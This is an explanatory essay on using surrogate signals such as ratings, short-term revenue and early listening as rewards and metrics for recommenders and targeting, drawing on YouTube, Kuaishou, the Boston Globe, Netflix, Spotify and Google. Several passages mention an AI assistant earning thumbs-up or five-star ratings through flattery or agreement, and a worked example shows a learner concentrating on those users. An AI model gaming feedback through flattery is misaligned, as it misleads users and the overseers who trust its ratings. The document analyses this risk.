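The predicted rating is a surrogate index whose outcome is a survey answer. The surrogates are early behaviour, such as time spent on the item, and the background facts include the user's history. The learning data come only from people who answered the survey, so comparability requires that people who ignored it would have given the same ratings, on average, as people with the same record who answered.

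The recommender is a learner that adjusts itself to earn a higher reward. Originally the reward was engagement, such as time spent. Christakopoulou and colleagues changed it to

reward = engagement × predicted chance of a four- or five-star rating

This reduced unsatisfying engagement but didn't significantly increase satisfying engagement. They got better results by setting the reward to zero whenever the predicted chance was below 0.75. An invented example shows the difference:

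| Video | Minutes watched | Chance of four or five stars | Reward by multiplication | Reward with the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.9 | 9 | 9 |
| B | 20 | 0.6 | 12 | 0 |

With multiplication alone, the longer video still wins despite its lower rating.

The Mozilla Foundation argues that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of people's well-being, whatever the company claims about satisfaction. In the published reward formula, satisfaction filters engagement rather than replacing it, so among videos with the same predicted rating, the one people watch for longer still gets a higher reward.

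Christakopoulou and colleagues compared the new recommender with one trained on engagement alone, in an A/B test lasting more than a month. Five-star ratings rose by 0.48%, and one- and two-star ratings fell by 1.89%. Because ratings are rare, the team relied mainly on a second model, which predicted a rating for every item. Based on the predicted ratings, satisfied engagement rose by 0.23% and unsatisfying engagement fell by 0.93%, both statistically significant. The changes are small partly because the new recommender was only one of several systems proposing items, and a separate system made the final choice.

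The second model is a better measure than the model used in training because it had different inputs and a different design. But both models were trained on survey answers, so both could be wrong in the same way about people who never respond. Likes and dislikes are a more independent check, because the satisfaction model in the reward used neither. Likes rose by 0.53% and dislikes fell by 1.11%. The 2025 conference version, *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, reports the same month-long results and no later follow-up.

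### The Learned Ranking Function

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, describe how YouTube puts the proposed videos in order. The system replaced a hand-designed formula, first on the page where people watch videos and then on the home page and in Shorts. Its main reward is satisfaction with the videos people watch, measured much as Christakopoulou and colleagues measured it. It ranks videos by

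score = click / (click + leave) × lift

Here "click" is the chance that someone looking at the video clicks on it, and "leave" is the chance that they leave the list at that point. Lift is the future satisfaction expected after a click, minus that expected if the person leaves without clicking. The subtraction matters because someone who leaves one list may find something better through search or on the home page.

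When Wu and colleagues set the value of leaving to zero, satisfaction from the watch page's recommendations rose by 0.2%, but satisfaction across YouTube fell by 0.46%, so a team that measured only the watch page would have chosen the version that was worse for YouTube as a whole.

The first version of the system raised the overall satisfaction measure by 0.21% (95% confidence interval 0.04% to 0.38%). Adding the chance of leaving to the formula raised it by another 0.66% (0.60% to 0.72%). The paper's subtitle refers to "long-term user satisfaction", but the tests lasted weeks and the system trains on viewing from the past few days. The measure adds up satisfaction over many videos, which is better than judging each click separately, but it doesn't show whether, a year later, viewers are still glad they watched those videos or still use YouTube.

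### Kuaishou's questionnaire-trained recommender

A more recent system comes from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform. In *SAQRec* (2024), Kepu Zhang of Renmin University and colleagues, some of them at Kuaishou, had already argued that questionnaires have advantages over likes because they record dissatisfaction as well as satisfaction, and because other people's answers don't influence respondents. But Kuaishou gets fewer than one answer per 10,000 video views. According to Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, it shows a questionnaire on about 0.5% of views, and people respond to fewer than 2% of those questionnaires.

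A model that learned from behaviour and questionnaires in the same way would barely register the questionnaires. The Kuaishou team therefore gave them a separate set of parameters, and training has three parts:

- The main model learns from behaviour which of two videos a person preferred.
- The questionnaire part learns to score videos that people called satisfying above those they called unsatisfying, without altering the main model.
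- A further step pushes the main model's ranking towards the questionnaire part's ranking. It adapts direct preference optimisation, a method for training language models on pairs of better and worse answers.

Only the main model ranks videos for users. All three parts train continuously, so new survey answers can affect recommendations without a wait for someone to retrain a separate satisfaction model.

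Kuaishou tested the system for seven days in two parts of its service.

| Measure | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-day retention | +0.042% | +0.043% |
| Watch time | +0.563% | +0.456% |
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.929% | +0.531% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.652% | −1.129% |
| Questionnaires with a positive or negative answer | +1.601% | +1.692% |

Li, He and colleagues describe the gains on core measures as statistically significant but don't give confidence intervals. The last row makes the two above it harder to interpret, because if more people gave a clear answer under the new system, part of the rise in satisfaction could come from a change in who answered.

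In *SaFRO* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2026), Kuaishou's search team uses "satisfaction" to mean a score inferred from behaviour rather than from a survey. If someone rewords a query, the score is zero. Otherwise, searching again soon and coming back the next day both raise it. However, as with Microsoft's deliberately worsened Bing results, a quick next search may mean that the person is still looking for the answer.

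### What platforms ask, and when

Survey answers depend heavily on wording. The practitioners whom Cunningham and colleagues consulted often got different results when they asked "Do you like this post?" than when they asked "Is this post good for the world?" On five-point scales, they struggled to get any answer other than four or five, since most posts meet a low standard such as "worth your time". YouTube has tried a scale on which every option but the lowest is positive: "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding".

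Several platforms experimented with the wording of their survey question until the answers matched their existing quality scores, so the answers are not independent evidence that the scores are right. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform could choose an innocuous question this way to justify a more controversial decision about which posts to demote.

The timing of a survey limits what viewers can know when they answer. Kuaishou asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" while the video is still playing, once someone has watched seven seconds or half of it. Li, He and colleagues see this as an advantage because they want to capture the experience of watching. But it works less well for videos that give recipes or medical advice, because viewers can't have tried the recipe or advice yet.

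Questions about single videos also don't capture regret about a whole evening, since someone could give each of thirty videos four stars and still wish they had stopped earlier. Platforms therefore ask about a person's last session or the service as a whole too, but changes to ranking rarely affect those answers enough to measure. Cunningham and colleagues report that effects on broad outcomes such as well-being are typically below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. To detect an effect of 0.05 reliably, a platform would need about 6,300 answers per group, which at a 2% response rate means inviting about 315,000 people per group. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a 2018 change meant to promote "meaningful social interactions" and found no difference in general well-being between people who had the change and a group held out from it for six months.

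### Who answers

According to *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019), online surveys have an average response rate of 0.75%, compared with 4.4% for surveys by post. A low response rate makes results noisy, but it biases them only if the people who answer differ from those who don't.

People who answer satisfaction surveys often differ from those who don't. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018) used a model to infer ratings for customer-service chats that nobody had rated, and concluded that those customers had probably had worse experiences than the ones who left ratings. Christakopoulou and colleagues also received mostly high ratings, and suspect that people prefer to answer about things they enjoyed. In training, they gave the rare low ratings three to five times the normal weight so that the model would learn to recognise unsatisfying items. They then rescaled its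 predictions to match the mix of ratings they had received. Neither step corrects for non-response, because all the ratings come from people who answered.

One correction is to give more weight to answers from people who seldom respond. Suppose a platform has 500 heavy users, 90% of them satisfied, and 500 light users, 60% of them satisfied. Heavy users respond 4% of the time and light users 1%:

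| | Answers | Satisfied answers | Weight per answer | Satisfied users represented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 20 | 18 | 1 / 0.04 = 25 | 450 |
| Light users | 5 | 3 | 1 / 0.01 = 100 | 300 |
| All | 25 | 21 | | 750 |

The raw answers suggest that 84% of users are satisfied (21 of 25). The weighted answers give the true figure, 75% (750 of 1,000).

*USM* (2024) takes a similar approach with a model that predicts who will submit a survey. In the quarter of cases where a response was least likely, the correction raised the chance of scoring a satisfied person above a dissatisfied one from 0.71 to 0.855. In A/B tests, survey reports of inappropriate content fell by 3.53%. But the accuracy check could use only submitted responses. If dissatisfied light users are less willing to respond than satisfied light users, weighting by how much people use the service won't correct the resulting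 bias.

*User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) explains that random assignment doesn't solve the problem either, because a treatment can change who answers. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied with the current version, and satisfied and dissatisfied users both respond at a rate of 2%. A new version reduces satisfaction to 75% and annoys dissatisfied users so much that they respond half as often. For every 100,000 users, the survey then collects 1,500 satisfied answers and 250 dissatisfied ones. Satisfaction appears to have risen to 86%, although it has fallen by five points. An analyst can correct this only by measuring everything that affects both satisfaction and willingness to answer.

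### Whether ratings predict who stays

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues organised were already using surveys about individual items. Several said that at least one of their models for predicting survey answers correlated with long-term retention. Some other surveys showed no such correlation, and the result depended on the survey's wording and on how the platform defined retention. Cunningham and colleagues write that they "do not know of any clear public evidence on this point".

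A correlation between ratings and return visits would be weak evidence, because people who love YouTube probably both rate its videos generously and keep coming back. A better test would be a year-long holdout group whose recommendations didn't use predicted ratings, but neither of the Google papers reports one.

Cunningham and colleagues cite Goodrow's history as evidence that retention rose in the long term after YouTube switched to watch time, but Goodrow reports only a 20% drop in views and the team's belief that viewers would get more value. YouTube's demotion of tabloid videos eventually raised watch time, but it was a test of a quality classifier, not of predicted ratings. Kuaishou's result comes closest to direct evidence, but the gain was about 0.04% in a one-week test that also changed the model's structure.

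The predictions are also not very accurate. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its models' predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, so they explained about 4% of the variation. Such predictions can still be useful for averages over millions of views. But a recommender that picks the videos with the highest predicted ratings will tend to pick those whose ratings the model overestimates. YouTube checks its predictions against survey answers withheld from training, which can reveal this kind of error among people who respond but not among those who don't.

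### Impulse and reflection

Platforms also have a reason to use ratings that doesn't depend on retention. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan explain in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) why even a platform that cared only about its users' welfare could be misled by their behaviour. In their model, a user has an impulsive side, which acts on immediate appeal, and a reflective side, which considers longer-term interests. The platform observes only the behaviour that results from both.

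In a simplified version with invented numbers, opening an app is worth 5 to the reflective side because the app shows the video the person came for. Each extra video subtracts 1 because the person would rather be doing something else. After every video, impulse keeps them watching with probability *p*, so they watch *p*/(1 − *p*) extra videos on average.

| *p* | Extra videos per visit | Value of a visit to the reflective side |
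|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | +4 |
| 0.8 | 4 | +1 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −4 |

As the platform makes its videos harder to stop watching, viewing rises and the value of each visit falls. Once that value is negative, the viewer's reflective side stops opening the app, and viewing drops to zero. Kleinberg and his co-authors derive this sudden quitting from their fuller model. They also show that more engagement can make viewers better off if it comes from content they value on reflection. Watch time alone can't distinguish the two cases, but a survey might.

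An audit of Twitter, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli et al., 2023), found such a gap between engagement and what people said they wanted. The researchers asked users about posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking had picked for them and about posts from a feed sorted by time. Users' stated wish to see political posts was 0.18 standard deviations lower for the algorithm's picks. If the answers follow a normal distribution, a user would prefer a political post picked by the algorithm to one from the time-sorted feed about 45% of the time. The gap is small, but a ranking meant to find what people want should score above 50%. Across all posts, users slightly preferred the algorithm's picks.

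Milli and colleagues also examined what would happen if Twitter ranked posts by these stated preferences. Users would see less anger and less hostility towards the other political side, but possibly also fewer views that differed from their own. A platform that asks people what they want therefore still has to decide which of their wishes to serve.

### A rating is also a short-term signal

Someone who rates a video seconds or days after watching it usually doesn't know its consequences. A system trained to maximize ratings will therefore favor whatever earns high ratings, regardless of the consequences, just as one trained to maximize clicks favors clickbait. Flattery from an AI assistant, for example, could earn five stars as easily as a thumbs-up. Goodrow acknowledges that someone may be "very satisfied" with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, and that YouTube still doesn't want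 to recommend it. For news and information, YouTube relies on human evaluators to judge whether videos are accurate and trustworthy, and lets those judgements override satisfaction.

Ratings are worth including in a surrogate index alongside behaviour, because a surrogate only has to improve the prediction of a long-term outcome, and ratings plainly contain information that viewing time lacks. Platforms can also survey users later, as researchers have begun to do with AI assistants. But these points don't justify treating ratings as the outcome itself, as the published YouTube systems do when they use predicted satisfaction as both the reward and the main measure of success.

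## The Boston Globe: does an average surrogate hold for each reader?

A company can also use a surrogate index to decide separately what each person gets. *The Boston Globe* did this with discounts for digital subscribers who might cancel. Its first offer cut the price from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. The discount pays for itself only if it keeps someone who would otherwise have left, and it costs the newspaper $15.52 for each subscriber who would have stayed anyway. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020) learned a rule for choosing who should get the discount to maximise revenue over three years.

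### How the researchers learned the rule

In August 2018 the researchers randomly gave the discount to 806 of about 45,000 subscribers. A model estimated each subscriber's risk of leaving, and people at higher risk had a higher chance of a discount, up to 50%. For more than 80% of subscribers the chance was below 2%. Because everyone had some chance and the researchers knew what it was, they could later correct for these differences.

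The researchers learned the index from subscriber records for 2015 to 2018. The surrogates were each subscriber's revenue in the first six months and the number of articles they read in each of the website's 20 most visited sections. Six months is long enough to see how people react when the discount ends and the price goes back up. The researchers later tried an index based on one month of data, which ends before the discount does, and the resulting rule did not detectably beat giving nobody a discount.

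Each subscriber then got two scores, one with the discount and one without. A score starts from a model's prediction based on the subscriber's characteristics. The option that the subscriber actually received also gets a correction:

score = predicted revenue + (index value − predicted revenue) / probability of receiving that option

Suppose the model predicts an index of $700 for a subscriber who gets the discount. The subscriber had a 10% chance of getting it and did, and six months later their index is $710. Their score is $700 + $10/0.1 = $800. Dividing by 0.1 counts the $10 difference ten times, once for this subscriber and once for each of nine similar people who got no discount. A single score is very noisy, since the same $10 difference would add $500 if the chance were 2%, but the errors average out over many subscribers. Finally, the researchers trained a classifier on the scores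 to identify which kinds of subscriber should get the discount.

The rule would have given the discount to 21% of subscribers. It favoured newer subscribers and people who read a moderate number of sports articles. It also included some people with a very low risk of leaving, whom a rule based on risk alone would have excluded.

### The predicted $4–5 million

According to the index, the rule would raise three-year revenue by $40 per subscriber compared with giving nobody a discount (95% confidence interval $10 to $75), or $1.7 million in total. In July 2019 the researchers ran a second experiment on about 95,000 subscribers, with six offers ranging from a thank-you email to a price of $3.99 a week for eight weeks. They estimated that a new rule learned from this experiment would add $30 per subscriber ($12 to $50), or $2.8 million. The abstract combines the two figures and reports that the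 approach "had a net-positive revenue impact in the range of $4-5 million".

Both figures are predictions, although that wording suggests the newspaper earned the money. Nobody applied the first rule to the people in the first experiment. In the second experiment, only 5,688 people, about 6%, received an offer, while the rule learned from it would have sent one to 77%.

The $40 is also surprisingly large. Spread over the 21% who would get the discount, it comes to about $190 each. To bring in that much, an eight-week discount would have to keep them subscribed about 30 weeks longer on average. The lower end of the confidence interval requires about nine extra weeks, which is easier to believe. The discounts given in the first experiment had a mostly negative estimated effect on revenue after 18 months. Yang and colleagues suggest that the benefit may take longer to appear and that the experiment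 did not target the best people for a discount.

### The comparison with a rule learned from actual revenue

After 18 months, the researchers could check the method against real revenue. They learned one rule from 18-month revenue as predicted by an index of the first six months, and another from the actual 18-month revenue. The index-based rule brought in an estimated $8 less per subscriber, with a 95% confidence interval from $24 less to $5 more. They conclude that the two rules are statistically indistinguishable and that the data exclude large losses.

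But a loss of $24 would be large next to a predicted three-year gain of $40. The experiment also had little chance of detecting a difference between the rules. The researchers evaluated them on a fifth of the data, which would contain only about 160 of the 806 discounted subscribers. Simulations before the experiment had made them suspect that it was too small, since it would reliably detect an effect on cancellations only if the discount cut them by more than 20%. The estimated cut was 28%, so the experiment could show that the discount worked, but the difference between two sensible ways of targeting it is likely to be much smaller. Sigerson and colleagues, including Eckles, say the comparison had low power.

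The two rules made the same choice for 72% of subscribers, compared with the 67% expected by chance if each rule independently gave the discount to a random 21% of people. The chance agreement would be mostly on whom to leave out. With 21% each and 72% agreement, only 7% of subscribers would get the discount under both rules.

The rule learned from actual revenue may not be a good benchmark either. *Doing More with Less* (Huang and Ascarza, 2024) shows that rules learned from true long-term outcomes can fail to improve those outcomes, particularly when the outcome is a total of many repeated actions, such as purchases. Unexplained differences between customers accumulate over time and make the effect of the offer hard to detect. In the paper's simulations and one real application, rules learned from an index of short-term signals performed better. An index-based rule could therefore match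 the rule learned from actual revenue and still be far from the best possible rule.

There is somewhat stronger evidence that the index worked better than short-term revenue. Rules based on two to six months of index data significantly beat giving no discounts, while rules that directly maximised revenue over one to six months did not. However, the paper compares both kinds of rule with giving no discounts, not with each other.

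### Why a personalised rule needs more than a good average

When a company makes the same change for everyone, the index's overestimates for some people may cancel its underestimates for others. These errors no longer cancel if the company uses the index to decide who gets the change. Yang and colleagues show that a targeting rule doesn't need the full surrogacy assumption as long as the index gets the sign of the effect right in every group that the rule can treat differently, even if it gets the size wrong. If a discount earns the newspaper $5 per reader in some group and the index predicts $50, offering it is still the right decision. But if the discount loses $5 per reader and the index predicts a gain, the newspaper loses money on everyone in that group, however accurate the index is on average.

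An invented example shows how an accurate average can lead to harm. For the majority of an assistant's users (80%), each extra thumbs-up adds 0.4 to later endorsement, perhaps because they click when an answer has helped them. For the minority (20%), it subtracts 0.2, because they click when the assistant agrees with them. The average effect is 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.28. The table compares two ways of raising average thumbs-up by five points. The first is a change that raises it by five points for everyone, and the second is a personalised learner that raises it only among the minority.

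| | Effect of one extra thumbs-up | Rise, same for everyone | Contribution to endorsement | Rise, personalised learner | Contribution to endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (80%) | +0.4 | 5 points | +0.016 | 0 | 0 |
| Minority (20%) | −0.2 | 5 points | −0.002 | 25 points | −0.010 |
| All users | +0.28 | 5 points | +0.014 | 5 points | −0.010 |

The average index predicts 0.05 × 0.28 = +0.014 in both cases, which is exactly right for the uniform change but has the wrong sign for the personalised one. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a learner will concentrate on the minority if their thumbs-up are the easiest to get. Endorsement falls once more than two-thirds of the extra thumbs-up come from the minority. If they all came from the majority, endorsement would rise by 0.020.

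An average index can also give wrong estimates without personalisation if the mix of people changes. Parast, Cai and Tian (2022), in *Using a Surrogate with Heterogeneous Utility to Test for a Treatment Effect*, construct a medical example in which a surrogate explains 99% of the treatment effect in men and 67% in women. A method that ignores this difference estimates an effect of 44.5 in a new study whether 95% of the patients are women or 95% are men. The true effect is 38.95 in the mostly female study and 74.05 in the mostly male one.

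### Letting the link differ between groups

The obvious remedy is to let the index depend on who the user is. In a regression, this means adding an interaction, which is a surrogate multiplied by a trait. If *x* is 1 for the minority and 0 for everyone else, the part of the index that depends on thumbs-up becomes

0.4 × thumbs-up − 0.6 × thumbs-up × *x*

*Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* uses a related approach at WeChat, predicting the long-term effect from user attributes as well as short-term metrics and the treatment. The approach outperformed existing methods in two experiments with more than a million users each.

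Estimating interactions takes a lot of data. If users split 80/20 into two groups with equally noisy data, estimating the difference between the groups' slopes takes 6.25 times as many users (1/0.8 + 1/0.2) as estimating the overall slope with the same precision. Each additional trait adds weights to estimate. The company must also have measured the trait that matters, and a user's profile doesn't record whether they tend to click when the assistant agrees. Even if the company has measured it, a slope learned from past behaviour within a group can reflect confounding.

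Parast and colleagues avoid assuming a particular form for the interaction. They predict a patient's outcome from earlier patients with similar surrogates and traits, giving the most similar patients the most weight. To keep the estimate cautious, they use the link found in the earlier study's control group for both arms of the new study. In the study with mostly women, their estimate is 17.95. This is further from the true 38.95 than the 44.5 was, but it is too low rather than too high, so a company using it is less likely to overstate a benefit.

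If a surrogate works in some groups and not in others, a company can use it for the groups where it works and wait for the true outcome in the rest. Knowlton and Parast (2025), in *Efficient Testing Using Surrogate Information*, use an earlier study to find the patients for whom the surrogate is strong. In the next study, they measure only the surrogate for those patients and the true outcome for everyone else. An assistant maker could rely on thumbs-up from the majority and collect later verdicts only from the minority, which would reduce the number of later verdicts by four-fifths.

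This depends on the surrogate being strong for the same people in both studies, which Knowlton and Parast call a strong and untestable assumption. To rule out the surrogate paradox, they also assume that the treatment does no harm on average to patients for whom the surrogate is weak. For patients for whom it is strong, they assume that the treatment has no harmful effect that bypasses the surrogate. These assumptions may be reasonable for a drug with a good safety record. A company worried about flattery can't make them, because it is trying to find out whether the new version does harm.

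### Partial pooling when each user has little data

A company could try to estimate a separate link for every user, but most users will have given only a few later verdicts. Partial pooling combines a user's own data with the average for everyone:

pooled slope = *w* × user's own slope + (1 − *w*) × average slope

*w* = variance of true slopes / (variance of true slopes + noise variance of the user's own slope)

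A user with many verdicts has little noise and a *w* near 1, while a new user gets almost the average. In the example, the true slopes have a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.058. Suppose the company has later verdicts from one minority user on ten answers that got a thumbs-up and ten that didn't. The user's own slope is the difference between the two endorsement rates, and its noise variance is at most 0.25/10 + 0.25/10 = 0.05. That makes *w* about 0.54. If the user's data happen to show the true slope of −0.2, the pooled slope is

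0.54 × (−0.2) + 0.46 × 0.28 = +0.02.

The pooled estimate has the wrong sign, even though the user's own data were exactly right. About 25 verdicts from this user would be needed to turn it negative. Partial pooling reduces the average error across all users by pulling estimates for unusual users towards the majority. Pooling with similar users instead of everyone would help if the company knew which traits made them similar. Pooling reduces noise but not confounding.

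### Checking the surrogate segment by segment

Another precaution is to test the surrogate separately in different segments of users. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) proposes an automated check for labeling a segment "fragile" if the effect on the surrogate in that segment has the opposite sign to the long-term effect on all users. In simulated experiments built from public data, 13% of segments were fragile in an advertising dataset and 68% in a video-recommendation dataset. Decisions based on the best surrogate still agreed with decisions based on the long-term outcome 98% of the time.

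That agreement is weak evidence, because almost every simulated treatment was beneficial. Launching all of them would have scored just as well, as did choosing the surrogate by its correlation alone. The 30 video experiments also used the same 7,176 people. Amudala acknowledges that the experiments were simulated and that some sign changes could be due to chance, since the method doesn't correct for testing many segments.

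A more basic problem is that the check doesn't measure the long-term effect within each segment. In the invented example, the uniform change raises thumbs-up in both groups and endorsement overall, so neither group counts as fragile, even though the change harms the minority. A segment where thumbs-up and endorsement both fell would count as fragile, even though the surrogate correctly predicted the fall in endorsement.

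A better test would compare the predicted and actual long-term effects within each segment. If the company already knew who belonged to the minority, this test could detect harm sooner than an overall comparison. The personalised learner lowers endorsement by five points in that group, and reliably detecting such a drop takes about 1,600 later verdicts from the group for each version. Detecting the one-point fall across all users takes nearly 40,000 for each version. But a company that searches 20 segments has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5% level if the tests are independent. Correcting for this nearly doubles the number of verdicts it needs in each segment.

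### Randomising the personalised rule

A company that doesn't know which groups exist can still run a long A/B test of the personalised rule against the ordinary version. In the example, this would reveal the one-point fall in endorsement, though the company would have to wait for the result and collect many more later verdicts. The test would also measure only the rule's average effect, so it wouldn't show whom the rule had harmed.

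The *Globe* researchers instead randomised the rule's individual decisions. They refitted the rule many times on random resamples of the first experiment's data. In the second experiment, each subscriber's chance of receiving an offer was the share of refits that recommended one. Subscribers for whom the evidence was unclear therefore had a real chance of getting an offer and a real chance of not getting one, and the researchers could use the results to evaluate other rules later. If every refit agrees about a subscriber, the decision for that person is not random, so Yang and colleagues suggest setting a minimum probability for each option.

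The second experiment also partly tested the first rule on new people. Offers tended to have larger effects on subscribers who were good candidates according to the first experiment's data, though this wasn't clear for every offer. The one discount used in both experiments had somewhat different effects over time. The researchers took this as a sign that conditions had changed and learned the new rule from the second experiment alone. But the difference could also have arisen because the *Globe* applied the discount automatically in the first experiment, while people in the second had to click a button within 24 hours.

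Testing is harder when the rule keeps learning during the experiment. Sigerson and colleagues point out that an algorithm trained on data from both arms will change even if nobody edits it. Keeping the arms' data separate creates another problem, because the tested algorithm then learns from different data than it would after launch.

### What cannot be learned about a single user

Even a perfect experiment can't show what a decision did for one person. A subscriber either got the discount in August 2018 or did not, so we can observe only one of that person's two possible three-year revenues. Random assignment solves this problem only for group averages. Suppose 60% of users later endorse an answer from the current version and 55% endorse one from the new version. The new version may have harmed 5% of users, who would have endorsed the current version's answer, and helped nobody. Or it may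 have harmed 45% and helped 40%. The experiment would give the same percentages either way. Dividing users by their traits can narrow this range, but people with identical records can still respond differently.

For short, repeated tasks, a company could randomly switch the same user between versions and average the results over many occasions. That would estimate how the user usually responds, provided one version's effects don't carry over into the next period. It would not work for an assistant's advice about whether to leave a job, because the user makes that decision once and sees the consequences of only one choice.

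## Netflix and Spotify recommenders: training a system on predicted long-term value

The *Globe*'s rule chose between a discount and no discount, and later among six offers. A recommender chooses from thousands or millions of items every time someone opens an app, and it keeps retraining on the results. Nobody can test those choices one by one, so engineers train the recommender to maximize a reward computed from each user's reactions. When that reward is a surrogate for a long-term outcome, the surrogate becomes a training target and is no longer just a measure.

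In the earlier studies of A/B tests, people designed the changes and analysts used a surrogate to evaluate them. A system trained on a surrogate instead searches for whatever raises it. *Driving User Satisfaction via Reward Shaping in a REINFORCE Recommender* (2022), which covers the survey-trained approach described above, argues that a recommender can optimize for what users want only to the extent that its reward signals approximate it.

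### Netflix's proxy reward

Netflix wants its recommender to increase retention, but a renewal follows weeks of viewing and is hard to credit to any one recommendation. In *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*, Pan, Tang and colleagues (2024) explain that the company therefore trains the recommender on a proxy reward, which combines a member's reactions to a title, such as playing it, finishing it and giving it a thumbs-up. They consider clicks alone a strong baseline but warn that optimizing too heavily for clicks promotes clickbait.

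Some of these reactions arrive late or never. A member may watch a few minutes of a series on the first evening and take weeks to finish it, and many never rate anything. If Netflix waited for complete data, the recommender would be out of date, especially for new titles. So other models predict the missing reactions from what the member has done so far, and the predictions improve as more behaviour comes in. Suppose the reward is 0.2 for playing a series, 0.5 for finishing it and 0.3 for a thumbs-up (the numbers are invented):

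| | Played | Chance of finishing | Chance of thumbs-up | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First evening | yes | 30% | 10% | 0.38 |
| After a week | yes | 90% | 25% | 0.73 |
| After a month | yes | finished | 25% | 0.78 |

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the predictions add no information beyond the early reactions. But a reward for finishing and liking a series is easier to reason about than a complicated function of early viewing. The predictions can also correct for biases in how members give feedback.

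Netflix revises the reward repeatedly. A team forms a hypothesis about what satisfies members, defines a new reward, trains a recommender on it and runs an A/B test. Repeated revision is necessary because models that do better on past data often do no better in live tests, or do worse. According to Pan and colleagues, this usually happens when the reward is not fully aligned with long-term satisfaction, so a better model earns more reward but leaves members less satisfied. They then adjust the reward to suit the improved model and test again.

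The post is useful evidence because the company is describing a problem with its own system, but it doesn't give the size or frequency of these failures. The remedy also depends on the metric used in the A/B test. If that metric is itself an early signal, a reward that raises it could still reduce retention a year later.

### Spotify's daily estimate of 60-day listening

Spotify had a similar delay with podcasts. It ranked shows by

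score = chance that someone tries the show when it appears on screen × expected days of listening in the following 60 days

The second factor favours shows that people come back to. But Spotify could learn it only from people who had discovered a show at least 60 days earlier, so all new shows got the same default value. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes how Spotify replaced the default with an estimate that it updates as listening data arrive.

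For each person who discovered an older show, Spotify has a record of whether they listened on each of 60 days. The researchers used these records to estimate how much shows differ from each other and, separately, how much listeners to the same show differ. For a new show, the model's estimate starts at the average for similar shows, such as those in the same category. As people try the show, their first days of listening move the estimate up or down. This is the partial pooling described in the previous section, applied to shows instead of users.

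The model also tracks the estimate's uncertainty. Suppose that, across older shows, average listening in the first ten days has a correlation of 0.9 with average listening over 60 days. If both follow a normal distribution, even data from a million early listeners would leave 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the variance between shows in 60-day listening unexplained. An index that treated the first ten days as a perfect surrogate would leave out this uncertainty.

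Zhang and colleagues simulated several methods on real listening records from 200 shows. A recommender that aimed for listeners to return on day two kept making poor choices throughout. One that waited for full 60-day results did about as badly until day 60. The version that updated daily did almost as well as a hypothetical recommender that could see all 60 days at once. But without what it had learned from older shows, it did no better than the recommender that waited. The method therefore depends on new shows being comparable to older ones. The first version of the work, *Impatient Bandits* (2023), came with public code and synthetic data that give similar results, so outsiders can check the method but not the findings about real listeners.

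Spotify then ran a two-month A/B test on a home-page shelf of podcasts new to the user. The control group had the older system with the 60-day wait.

| Change per recommendation seen | All shows | Recently released shows |
|---|---|---|
| People trying the show | slightly lower | nearly +30% |
| Days of listening over 60 days | +7% | over +50% |
| Minutes of listening over 60 days | over +10% | over +50% |

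Both groups saw about the same number of recommendations for recent shows, but the new system recommended fewer shows that people soon dropped and more that they kept listening to. These results are actual 60-day outcomes, so they are stronger evidence than YouTube's predicted satisfaction ratings. The overall result would have looked like a small loss if the system had been judged by how many people tried a show.

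However, the test counted only listening that followed directly from a recommendation on the shelf. A new podcast may replace one the person would otherwise have heard, so the figures don't show that people used Spotify more or kept their subscriptions longer. The system also always put the highest-scoring shows first. The algorithm that Zhang and colleagues analyse mathematically sometimes recommends a show because its value is uncertain, and the test didn't measure whether that helps.

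After 60 days, Spotify replaces its prediction with the real figure, so a show that starts well but doesn't last will lose its advantage. This doesn't help if a show raises its 60-day figure without being more worthwhile, for example by splitting each weekly episode into seven short daily ones.

### Google's search for early signs of regular use

In *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* (2022), Wang, Sharma and colleagues at Google chose a more distant outcome: turning occasional visitors to a large recommendation platform into regular ones. Only about 2.3% of two million occasional users became regular within five months. Among users followed for ten months, the change took 15 weeks on average. A system trained directly on this outcome would have very few successes to learn from, and they would arrive late.

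The researchers looked for behaviour in the first four weeks that predicted who would become a regular visitor. They considered the variety of topics people watched, how often they watched the same item again, how much of each item they watched, and how soon they returned to particular pages. Given one user who became a regular visitor and one who didn't, their model picked out the regular visitor 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the two users had been similarly active at the start, it was right 57% to 63% of the time.

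Topic variety and the time between visits to the home page were among the strongest predictors across most activity levels, so Wang and colleagues chose them as surrogates. They argue that a behaviour that predicts well in many samples of users is more likely to be a cause. This is weak evidence of causation, because having more free time could increase both variety and later visits in every sample.

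The measure of variety also matters. People who became regular visitors watched more topics, but they concentrated more on their favourites. The chosen measure, entropy, is −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of a person's viewing that each topic receives. It tends to rise with the number of topics, so a reward for entropy encourages the first of these changes and can work against the second. In the first experiment, the reward for an item that someone watched became

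original reward × exp(5 × change in entropy)

Suppose someone has watched five cooking videos and five football videos in the past two weeks, and each video has one topic. A sixth cooking video lowers entropy slightly, so its reward is multiplied by 0.98, while a first gardening video's reward is multiplied by 3.3. The second experiment multiplied an item's reward by 11 if the person soon came back to the home page and watched something properly.

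In live A/B tests, the variety reward increased a measure of overall enjoyment and a proxy for long-term visits, and the gains grew during the experiment. The home-page reward increased visits, mainly among people who had rarely visited before, and the number of satisfying views also rose.

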